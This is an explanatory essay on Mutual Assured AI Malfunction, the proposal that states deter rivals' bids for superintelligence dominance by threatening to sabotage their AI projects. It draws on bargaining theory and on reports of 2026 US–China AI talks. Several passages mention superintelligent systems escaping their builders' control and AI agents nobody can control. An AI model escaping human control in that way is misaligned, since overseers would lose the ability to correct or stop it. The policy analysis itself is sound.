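# Threatened sabotage of rival AI projects as a backstop for power-sharing agreements

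## Superintelligence, power-sharing and deterrence: the background

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. If one state built it well before the others, it might gain enough power to dictate terms to all of them, which gives states a reason to agree in advance to share that power. But whichever state gets ahead may then do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. The agreement therefore needs a backstop, a measure that takes effect if a party breaks it and so deters parties from doing so. One candidate is a standing threat of sabotage, in which states would disable the AI project of any rival that tried to gain sole control. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief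 AI officer, proposed in March 2025.

### From superintelligence to dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence more as a way to speed up the invention of every future weapon than as a weapon itself. It distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests, although their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on their survival. One example is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear deterrent. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on to strike back, or make missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived a first attack. A strategic monopoly is close to what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that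 no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist effectively.

A lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when AI develops faster. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of MAIM by the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, puts China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measured capability. A six-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if that number doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. People who expect dominance think something like the faster case could come about through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the MAIM paper on the grounds that the gap between the two sides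 endangers a rival, and that a short gap in time could become a wide gap in capability once development accelerates.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap will open. In the years they describe, capabilities advanced slowly enough for a rival to keep up, and there may never be a sudden jump. A state that fell behind might also steal trained models, which are sets of files. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely take those files from American companies if it wanted to. Even without leading in AI, a state can probably harden its nuclear systems against AI-enabled attack, so it may keep its ability to retaliate.

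Some of these doubts are stronger than others. Theft closes the gap only for a thief with enough chips to run the stolen model, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on the number of chips as well as on the quality of the AI. During a recursion the thief would also have to keep stealing, because each copy would soon be out of date. The survival of nuclear forces is a better objection, but it applies only to a strategic monopoly. A state could still achieve subnuclear dominance and impose many of its demands on its neighbours. The pace of progress up to 2025 cannot settle whether a sudden jump will happen, because the case for one concerns fully autonomous AI research, which nobody was doing in those years.

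The winner would also have to control what it had built. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang wrote that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If he is right, coming first might not bring any state dominance. Other states would still have reason to worry. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that loses control of its AI a danger to all others, as is one that keeps control and uses it.

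### Agreeing to share power

In a power-sharing agreement, the parties agree not to use advanced AI to dominate one another, and to divide control over it or its benefits. Two governments could share control by running one superintelligent system together, under a rule that it takes no major action without the consent of both. They could share benefits while one government keeps control and gives the other a fixed share of the income, medicines or computing time. Or they could merely abstain from any bid for dominance, meaning any AI project that could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, while each continues to build less powerful systems at home.

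The choice between these matters most when relations worsen. A state with a share of the benefits but not of the control depends on the owner's goodwill, because the owner can withhold them. Joint control gives each side a veto, but it requires rivals to run their most valuable technology through a common institution. Abstention needs the least institutional structure, but it preserves the existing balance of power rather than dividing power, so it meets only half of the definition. Wildeford and Delaney discuss a settlement of this kind, in which the United States and China negotiate a deliberate slowdown of AI development.

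States could want a power-sharing agreement long before they know what superintelligence should be used for. They disagree about how to distribute wealth, how much authority to give machines and what makes a government legitimate, and a negotiation that had to settle these questions first would probably never finish. Dividing power leaves them open, because no party can decide them alone and each can still try to persuade the others, or change its own mind, later.

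A little arithmetic shows when this would appeal to a purely self-interested government. Let sole control be worth 1 to that government, a rival's sole control 0, and a shared outcome *s*. Say it expects to win a race with probability *p*, and expects the race to end in catastrophe for everyone, also worth 0, with probability *q*. Racing is then worth *p*(1 − *q*), and the government should prefer to share whenever

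*s* > *p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and sharing power is worth 0.6 (*s*). A government with an even chance of winning does better by sharing, even if the race carries no danger. A confident leader with a 0.7 chance of winning (*p*) would rather race if there were no risk of catastrophe (*q*), but a one-in-five risk lowers the value of racing to 0.56, which makes sharing better again. Overconfidence can prevent a deal, because if both governments put their own chances at 0.7, both may refuse to share even though at least one of them is wrong.

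The case against sharing appeals most to a state that expects to lead and thinks well of its own values. For such a state, *s* may be low. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM could lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic. The same objection would apply to a power-sharing agreement between a democracy and an autocracy. How much weight the objection should get depends on whether the state can be confident of winning and whether its future governments would deserve the power.

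### Deterrence and the nuclear model

No court can enforce such an agreement against the great powers, so enforcement depends on what the parties can do to one another. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain. A state names a red line, which is an act or capability that would trigger a response, and threatens that response. The threat can deter only if it is credible, meaning that the other side believes the state would carry it out.

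One can write the bargain down. A state that considers crossing a red line stands to gain *G* if it succeeds, which it expects to do with probability *p*. Trying costs it *c*. It also expects, with probability *r*, to suffer a penalty *L*. It goes ahead when

*pG* > *c* + *rL*.

Deterrence by denial changes *p* by making an act likely to fail, as air defences around a city do. Deterrence by punishment changes *rL* by threatening harm beyond the failure itself, such as bombing the attacker's cities in return.

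Threatening to sabotage an AI project is mainly denial, since the sabotage would deprive the rival state of the superintelligence it was hoping for. Unlike air defences, which are already in place when the bombers arrive, sabotage requires a government to decide at the time to attack another great power. The threat therefore affects *p* only to the extent that the rival believes the government would carry it out. The rival can also use denial. Wildeford and Delaney describe how a state could protect its AI project so well that would-be saboteurs see little point in trying.

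The MAIM paper and its critics both argue from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side deters the other by threatening punishment. Under MAD, each of two nuclear powers could absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker with its remaining weapons, so neither gains by striking first. Neither has to stop the other's missiles or forbid the other to own them. Wildeford and Delaney attribute this stability to seven conditions: a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line; the victim can see it coming in time to react; the victim knows who launched it; the victim's own weapons very probably survive; those weapons very probably reach their targets; nuclear weapons do not easily slip out of their owners' control; and both sides understand all of this. For AI, they judge the clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding to be missing,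 and the other three conditions to be uncertain. The nuclear model itself still has official support. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

### The US–China AI dialogue in late 2026

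During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. On Friday 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communication about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the dialogue need not cover superintelligence in the sense defined above.

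ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese and American texts side by side. Their sentences are nearly the same, but the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". The White House said that the two sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two sides differ more seriously over where the talks should lead. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman presented them as a step towards global rules with the United Nations at the centre. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

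The proposed topics are mostly dangers that the US and China both face, rather than the danger each poses to the other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. On 10 November he added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

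The incident channel is more closely related to sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raises the case of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A working channel could help, but Berkowitz noted that in September it was not clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

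Reports conflict on how many rounds of talks there have been. Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, described the November talks as the first. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had already chaired a first round in September, and the next would follow on 27 November. UDN's report was written before the November round and covers only the preparations for it.

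Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this understanding is thin. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes it. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention its military use. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

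None of these announcements is a power-sharing agreement, because none divides control over superintelligence or its benefits, or includes a promise not to seek dominance. The competition continues. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The day after, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times, which credits CBS News for the remark. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

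## Why a promise to share power may not be believed

A power-sharing agreement could fail even if both governments wanted it and understood each other perfectly, because whichever one pulls ahead will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The standard account comes from research on the causes of war, chiefly *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). In this section, the leader is the state that expects to reach superintelligence first, and the rival is the other state.

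### A deal that both sides prefer

Fearon asks why wars happen when both sides would do better to agree on the outcome beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

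An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides fail to settle somewhere in the range, as well as why they want the prize. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. To get better terms, states may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. Or they may agree about everything except whether one of them will keep the deal.

Even if joint control of a superintelligence proved technically impossible, there would still be bargains that both states preferred to conflict, though these would also depend on promises. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle leave no bargain to strike, but he thinks this is rare because states can usually compensate each other in some other way. Powell rejects the idea that indivisibility can rule out a bargain. Two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war, and both would be better off because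 they would save the cost of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to give up the prize.

### How a shift in power undoes the deal

Suppose the leader and the rival have found a split of power that both prefer to conflict. Superintelligence then makes the leader much stronger. The leader would now do far better in a conflict, so it can demand a new split and expect the rival to give in. The rival can foresee this, and if it expects less from the new split than from a conflict today, it has reason to make a preventive attack, which is meant to stop the leader from becoming stronger.

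In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. The rival can likewise distrust the leader without fearing an attack. The mistrust comes from their situation, in which one of them will have a reason to go back on its word. It arises even though each side knows what the other wants and both would like to avoid a conflict, and it doesn't require the leader to be greedy or dishonest.

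Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But once Russia was stronger, it could have pursued a somewhat more aggressive policy there and Austria would have had to accept it, so Russia would have been drawn into that policy whatever it had originally intended. This fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself. Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

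Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If states believe that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to go to war to keep it from their adversaries, especially those that cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could achieve complete domination, but a state that expects to be dominated may still attack, even if it is mistaken.

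### The condition for a preventive attack

A simple model gives the point at which the rival would attack. All quantities are shares of the total benefits at stake. In a conflict today, the rival would win a share *w*₁ on average, but after the shift it would win only *w*₂. The losses from conflict are *c* for the rival and *d* for the leader. The model counts only benefits after the shift, on the assumption that they far outweigh those before it.

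Today the rival will accept no less than *w*₁ − *c*, which it could get by fighting. After the shift, the leader could get 1 − *w*₂ − *d* by fighting, so it will never leave the rival more than *w*₂ + *d*. The rival attacks if the most it could keep later is less than it could get by fighting now. This happens when

*w*₁ − *w*₂ > *c* + *d*.

In words, the rival attacks when the fall in the share it could win exceeds both sides' costs of conflict combined.

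Suppose the rival would win a share of 0.50 now and 0.05 after the shift, and that a conflict reduces the rival's payoff by 0.15 and the leader's by 0.10.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's expected share in a conflict, before costs | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Smallest share the rival would accept | 0.35 | 0 |
| Largest share the leader would leave it | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Any split that gives the rival between 0.35 and 0.60 suits both sides today. After the shift, the rival can hold at most 0.15, whatever the leader promised, so it attacks before the shift happens. The most it can hold falls by 0.45, which is more than the 0.25 that the two sides would together lose by fighting.

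The attack leaves the rival with 0.35 and the leader with 0.40 on average, whereas an even split that lasted would have given each of them 0.50. The leader would therefore willingly bind itself to keeping the split if it could.

This is a version of Powell's condition, which compares the growth in what the leader could secure by fighting with the surplus from peace, or what remains after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 0.25. Fearon's original condition is easier to meet because he treats the damage from war as a one-time loss. That loss is trivial beside an endless stream of future benefits, so for very patient states almost any lasting shift in power would justify an attack. In Powell's main examples, war permanently destroys a fraction of the benefits, and only a large shift justifies an attack. A brief act of sabotage is probably closer to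 Fearon's one-time loss, while a nuclear war resembles Powell's permanent loss.

### What the model assumes

The condition holds only under strong assumptions. Each state acts as a single rational decision-maker, knows what the other wants and can do, and is indifferent to risk. The two can divide the benefits in any proportion. The shift in power is certain, sudden and permanent, and only fighting can prevent it. A conflict settles the matter for good, because the winner takes everything that is left.

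The last assumption fits sabotage badly. An attack on data centres might delay a leader's project by a year or two, after which the leader could rebuild and the rival would face the same choice again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related objection, that the theory did not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider limited attacks that would only temporarily lower an adversary's chance of acquiring a new weapon. They leave such attacks out of their model because states would launch them for the same reasons as a full war. A state would choose between the two by weighing the smaller losses from a limited attack against the need to repeat it.

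The result also depends heavily on the costs of conflict, which Fearon measures relative to what the winner stands to gain. If superintelligence is an enormous prize, even a destructive conflict may have low costs by this measure, and a modest shift in power could be enough to provoke one. Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If fear of retaliation raised the rival's cost from 0.15 to 0.40, the combined costs would be 0.50, and the rival would accept a poor share rather than attack.

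Staying armed costs nothing in this model. Powell includes that cost in a separate model and finds that a state may prefer war, even without any shift in power, if deterring its adversary year after year costs more than fighting. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. A power-sharing agreement that required each side to keep a permanent capacity for sabotage would also impose a continuing expense, though probably a much smaller one.

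### If the shift is gradual

Powell's argument applies to shifts in power that are both large and rapid. If the rival's power declines slowly, the leader has time to offer compensation while the rival is still strong enough to insist on it. The rival also has less reason to accept the compensation and then attack, because its chances in a conflict worsen as it waits.

Using the numbers from the example, suppose instead that the rival's share in a conflict falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.05, and that the leader hands over all the benefits until the decline is complete. If both governments discount future benefits at 5 per cent a year, this keeps the peace only if the decline takes at least a little more than five years. At 20 per cent, the minimum is somewhat more than one year. These terms are generous, and the calculation assumes that the total benefits stay the same size. If superintelligence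 multiplied them, the benefits available beforehand would do little to make up for losing a share of what came later.

If AI keeps improving at the pace Wildeford and Delaney describe for 2022 to 2025, the rival may never face a loss large enough to justify an attack. An intelligence recursion that gave the leader dominance within months would leave almost no time for compensation.

The leader could also make the shift smaller by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that this may be in the leader's interest, because a weaker leader is less likely to provoke an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. In the example, the leader would have to leave the rival strong enough to expect a share of at least 0.25 in a later conflict. Joint control of the superintelligent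 system might achieve this, because the rival would hold part of the source of power. Promising the rival a share of the income would not be enough, because the leader could stop paying.

Bas and Coe are more doubtful. A transfer made before a new weapon arrives changes the starting balance of power but not how much the weapon will shift it, so the side that expects to fall behind will ask for more. If the weapon is very powerful, the concessions needed could threaten the survival of the state making them. Their argument applies better to transfers of territory or money than to a share in the weapon itself.

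Handing over a source of power can also create a new commitment problem. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the advantage to press for more. Powell, discussing later work by Fearon, explains that states can avoid war over such concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but that a single concession that changes it a lot is dangerous. Some parts of an AI project are therefore easier to share than others. A leader could deliver chips in small lots and stop if relations worsened, but it could not take back a copy of a superintelligent model once it had handed one over.

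### Leaders who value their word, and domestic checks

Some leaders would keep a promise even if it left them considerably worse off, perhaps because they are honest or want others to trust them in future. Suppose that breaking the agreement would make the leader worse off by an extra amount *h*, through lost reputation or a bad conscience. The leader will then leave the rival up to 0.15 + *h* after the shift. The rival needs at least 0.35, so *h* must be at least 0.20, or a fifth of everything at stake.

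Reputation is a weaker restraint here than in ordinary diplomacy, where states often keep agreements because they will need each other's cooperation again. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot help them, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a similar position, since it would no longer need its rival's goodwill or have to fear its revenge. It might still care about the opinion of allies and its own citizens.

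The rival also has to trust leaders who have not yet taken office. Suppose the two governments agree on an even split, and a broken promise would leave the rival with nothing. The rival needs at least a 70 per cent chance that the promise will hold, because 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35. If each government had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that four in a row would keep it would be only about 66 per cent.

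Domestic institutions such as a legislature, courts or a divided cabinet could make it harder for one person to abandon the agreement. But the rival would have to believe that these institutions would resist, and that they would keep their powers after superintelligence arrived. The institutions might also favour breaking the agreement if the public came to see it as a gift to a foreign adversary.

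Domestic politics can also make conflict more likely. Powell models a country in which two factions compete for power and the one in office decides between settlement and war. A faction that would be safer in office after a victory may choose war even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. The country should accept any settlement that gives it more than 40 per cent. But suppose also that whoever governs keeps 90 per cent of the country's share, and that the faction in office has a 50 per cent chance of staying there after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. That faction will reject anything below about 66 per cent. The other country will concede at most 60 per cent, so they fight.

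Control of a superintelligence could be such a prize. A government that expected this control to secure its position at home would have a private reason, apart from the national interest, to break a power-sharing agreement. The rival's government might likewise gain politically from a successful attack.

### If nobody knows whether power will shift

The analysis so far assumes that the rival knows the shift is coming, but with superintelligence it would have to guess. Suppose the shift has only one chance to occur. If the rival would get a share of 0.50 without a shift and 0.15 if the leader pulled ahead, it would attack once it thought a shift was more than about 43 per cent likely. The leader could raise that threshold to about 56 per cent by conceding 0.60 if no shift occurs.

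Bas and Coe build this kind of uncertainty into a model of how new weapons spread. In each round, either state may acquire the weapon by chance, so states must act on the shift in power they expect. They may attack when no shift would have happened, or hold back just before a large one. War is more likely when states think a large, lasting shift is probable. How long the shift would last matters for AI because a rival that could copy the leader's system within a few months would have much less to fear.

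One of Bas and Coe's examples is the early nuclear age. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. The United States was then the only nuclear power and knew the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but took no forceful action to stop the work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Bas and Coe argue that the United States hesitated partly because it expected the Soviet Union to need much longer. They claim to have only some evidence for this, and other historians emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to starting one.

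In the model, war can also break out before either side has the new weapon, which is relevant now, when no state has superintelligence. The danger is greater if one side is more likely to get the weapon, and if both expect a war once somebody does. In Bas and Coe's model, unlike in Fearon's, fear of a later war can be a reason to fight now.

They treat the arrival of the weapon as something neither state controls, which fits a tribe waiting for a ship that sells muskets better than a government deciding whether to fund an AI project. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, instead treat the shift as a choice, arguing that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the leader holds back because it knows that going ahead would bring a preventive attack, and the two sides stay at peace. If the leader can hide the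 investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret, before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the leader is building anything.

When investment is hidden, neither side has a safe policy. The leader could always build in secret if the rival never attacked on suspicion, but the rival would have no reason to attack if the leader never built. In an earlier model by Debs and Monteiro, as Bas and Coe describe it, the potential builder therefore sometimes tries to get the weapon and the other state sometimes attacks, and neither can be sure what the other will do. The rival could then attack an honest leader over a project that did not exist.

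Better information does not always prevent war. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, when Hitler's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia made the British government more certain that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than accommodate. Better information about an AI project could also lead to conflict if the leader had already decided to go ahead whatever the rival threatened.

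In Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, the rival relies on its own threat rather than the leader's promise. Fearon makes the related point that if the rival could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to attack now. A standing threat of sabotage is one way to attempt this commitment. But the threat also has a credibility problem, because once the leader is much stronger, the rival may be better off giving in than fighting.

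## What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes

A standing threat of sabotage restrains the leader only if the leader believes it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states need to do little to create this belief, because they already have a strong motive and the means to disable a rival's bid for dominance, and any government considering such a bid can work this out. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and any attack meant to disable or delay a rival's AI project a maiming attack.

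### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence endangers other states whether or not its builder keeps control of it (summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, 2025). Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project even if they don't know whether the builder will keep control or can be trusted.

If the builder keeps control of its system, the danger to rivals depends on how far ahead the builder is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that if the United States got far enough ahead, China might fear the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. A system that escapes control is dangerous regardless of the builder's lead, and it threatens the builder's allies too. But the builder is unlikely to agree that it will lose control, because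 a government that expected to would have its own reason to stop.

The next claim is that states can disrupt one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, give several reasons. The most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Developers could reduce these weaknesses, but doing so would slow their research, and they might lose their lead.

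Hendrycks and colleagues take their boldest step when they conclude from states' motive and means that they "will act to disable threatening AI projects". The previous section's condition for a preventive attack may be harder to meet than it looks, because the attacker must also count the harm from the other side's response. Being dominated would be an enormous loss, and a cyberattack may take few resources, but a nuclear power's response could do very great harm.

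In the last step, would-be monopolists foresee all this and don't start, because they expect to lose the project before it is complete. The standoff would then postpone superintelligence without any state having to attack or sign a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, because the threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe. The lowest rung is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building. The next rungs are covert sabotage, then cyberattacks that the attacker makes little effort to hide, then physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary,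 and they want states to improve their cyber capabilities so that they can stop at a lower rung.

A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's critique contains a less obvious example of a maiming attack, which is stealing a rival's trained model. Theft arguably counts because it narrows the capability gap that made the rival dangerous. It might also be the least provocative kind of attack, since the victim still has its project. But it would spread the dangerous system to a second state, which makes matters worse if the main worry is loss of control.

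*Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) identifies two purposes for the ladder. It gives the builder several chances to back down before anyone does serious damage, and it lets an attacker that doesn't know what will work try a mild measure first and see whether a stronger one is necessary. The essay also notes that the top rung, attacking a state's other assets, differs in kind from the rest because it is punishment, whereas damaging an AI project is denial.

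### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to maintain the standoff. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences. A superpower with good defences might have thought it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so both agreed to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep AI projects vulnerable in a similar way, by agreeing not to harden their data centres so much that rivals could no longer disable them.

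*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states agree on the escalation ladder in advance. If each government knows how its rivals would respond to a bid for dominance, it is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. The lower death toll would make the threat more believable, since a government might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a suburb, but it would also make an attack more tempting. Whether the measure adds to stability depends on which effect is larger, and that depends on how easily a government could mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one.

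Inspections are meant to reduce the risk of such mistakes. A state that could look inside its rival's data centres would not have to rely on spies, and could leave alone any data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues speculate that AI systems might carry out some inspections. An AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention ways to verify where chips are.

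Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to obtain inspections from a reluctant rival. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't carry out its threat until it sees that its rival has crossed a red line, and it needs the inspections to see this. The state could threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but this would look like blackmail and the rival would have reason to resist.

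The objection is sound if a state can learn nothing about a rival's project without inspections. But espionage would probably reveal something, and a state could treat visible acts, such as refusing to admit inspectors or building a huge underground data centre, as suspicious. It would then be threatening a project that it could not prove to be dangerous. That may be a workable way to begin, but the threat would be much broader than one that applies only to bids for dominance.

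Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches that would let more than one state halt AI development. If such a switch worked, a state could stop a rival's project without attacking anyone. A joint switch would come closer to shared control than anything else in the proposal, because each state could veto the other's most advanced work. It would also require the most cooperation, since each government would have to let a rival interrupt a project on its territory.

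The proposal also places two conflicting demands on security. MAIM is part of a larger strategy that includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, which the Center for AI Safety's summary says requires states to guard trained models like classified intelligence. But rival states must be able to spy on the same projects and sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses a similar arrangement called "Threat of Sabotage", says security has to be strong enough to keep out non-state actors and weak enough to let in other countries. The range between those limits may be wide today, because a major intelligence agency can do far more than a terrorist group. Advanced AI could narrow it by giving small groups some of the same abilities.

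Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, but more stable versions include verification and enforcement. The more stable versions therefore involve promises that the leader has reason to break. These promises are easier to enforce than a promise to share power after superintelligence exists, because burying a large data centre takes years, and a rival that noticed the work could respond before the balance of power had changed much.

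### The intended end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want MAIM to hold back superintelligence forever. They hope that states that avoid an all-out race will grow rich from ordinary AI, trade more with one another and become less hostile. The states could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, accepting little risk and negotiating how to share the benefits.

The proposal is linked to power-sharing because sabotage threats would prevent any state from reaching superintelligence alone, so states could still reach it together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to MAIM, stress that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a state that tries to slow its adversary by racing also has to speed up its own work. The extra time would be valuable only if governments used it to negotiate.

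The description of the end is short and leaves the hardest terms unsettled: who would supervise the recursion, and whether supervisors could stop it if the state hosting it objected. Sharing benefits also gives other states less than sharing control would, because the owner of the finished system could withhold the benefits, and by then the threat to disable the project might no longer deter it. To remove this danger, joint supervision during development would have to become joint control afterwards.

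Hendrycks and Khoja discuss the transition more than the end state. In their view, wary states would not accept a voluntary halt to AI development without a way to detect and stop violations. Threats of sabotage would serve this purpose at first, and verification could gradually take over part of that role. They call the tools of MAIM "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce.

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had proposed the opposite order, with an agreement first and force used to enforce it. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023) calls for an international moratorium on large training runs. Governments would limit the computing power anyone could use in training, lower the limit over time, and allow no exceptions, even for themselves. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, its members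 should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky starts with an agreement and uses force to protect it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues start with the ability to use force, which may lead to an agreement. Yudkowsky's version is more obviously a backstop in the sense used here, and its red line is physical and comes early. But it depends on governments accepting a moratorium before they are threatening one another, and he wants them to stop treating AI as a conflict between national interests. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that this conflict will continue and try to make use of it.

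### A description or a recommendation?

One can read MAIM as a description of how states already behave or as advice on how they should. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the two. The reply posted under their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer, and separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can monitor and cripple any rival AI project that needs a lot of computing power in one place, and have reason to do so if the project threatens them. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes.

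The descriptive claim differs between publications. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM is already the default condition. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article published the same week, Hendrycks and Schmidt predict that it "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's recommendations would make more stable. In this last version, states still have to build most of MAIM.

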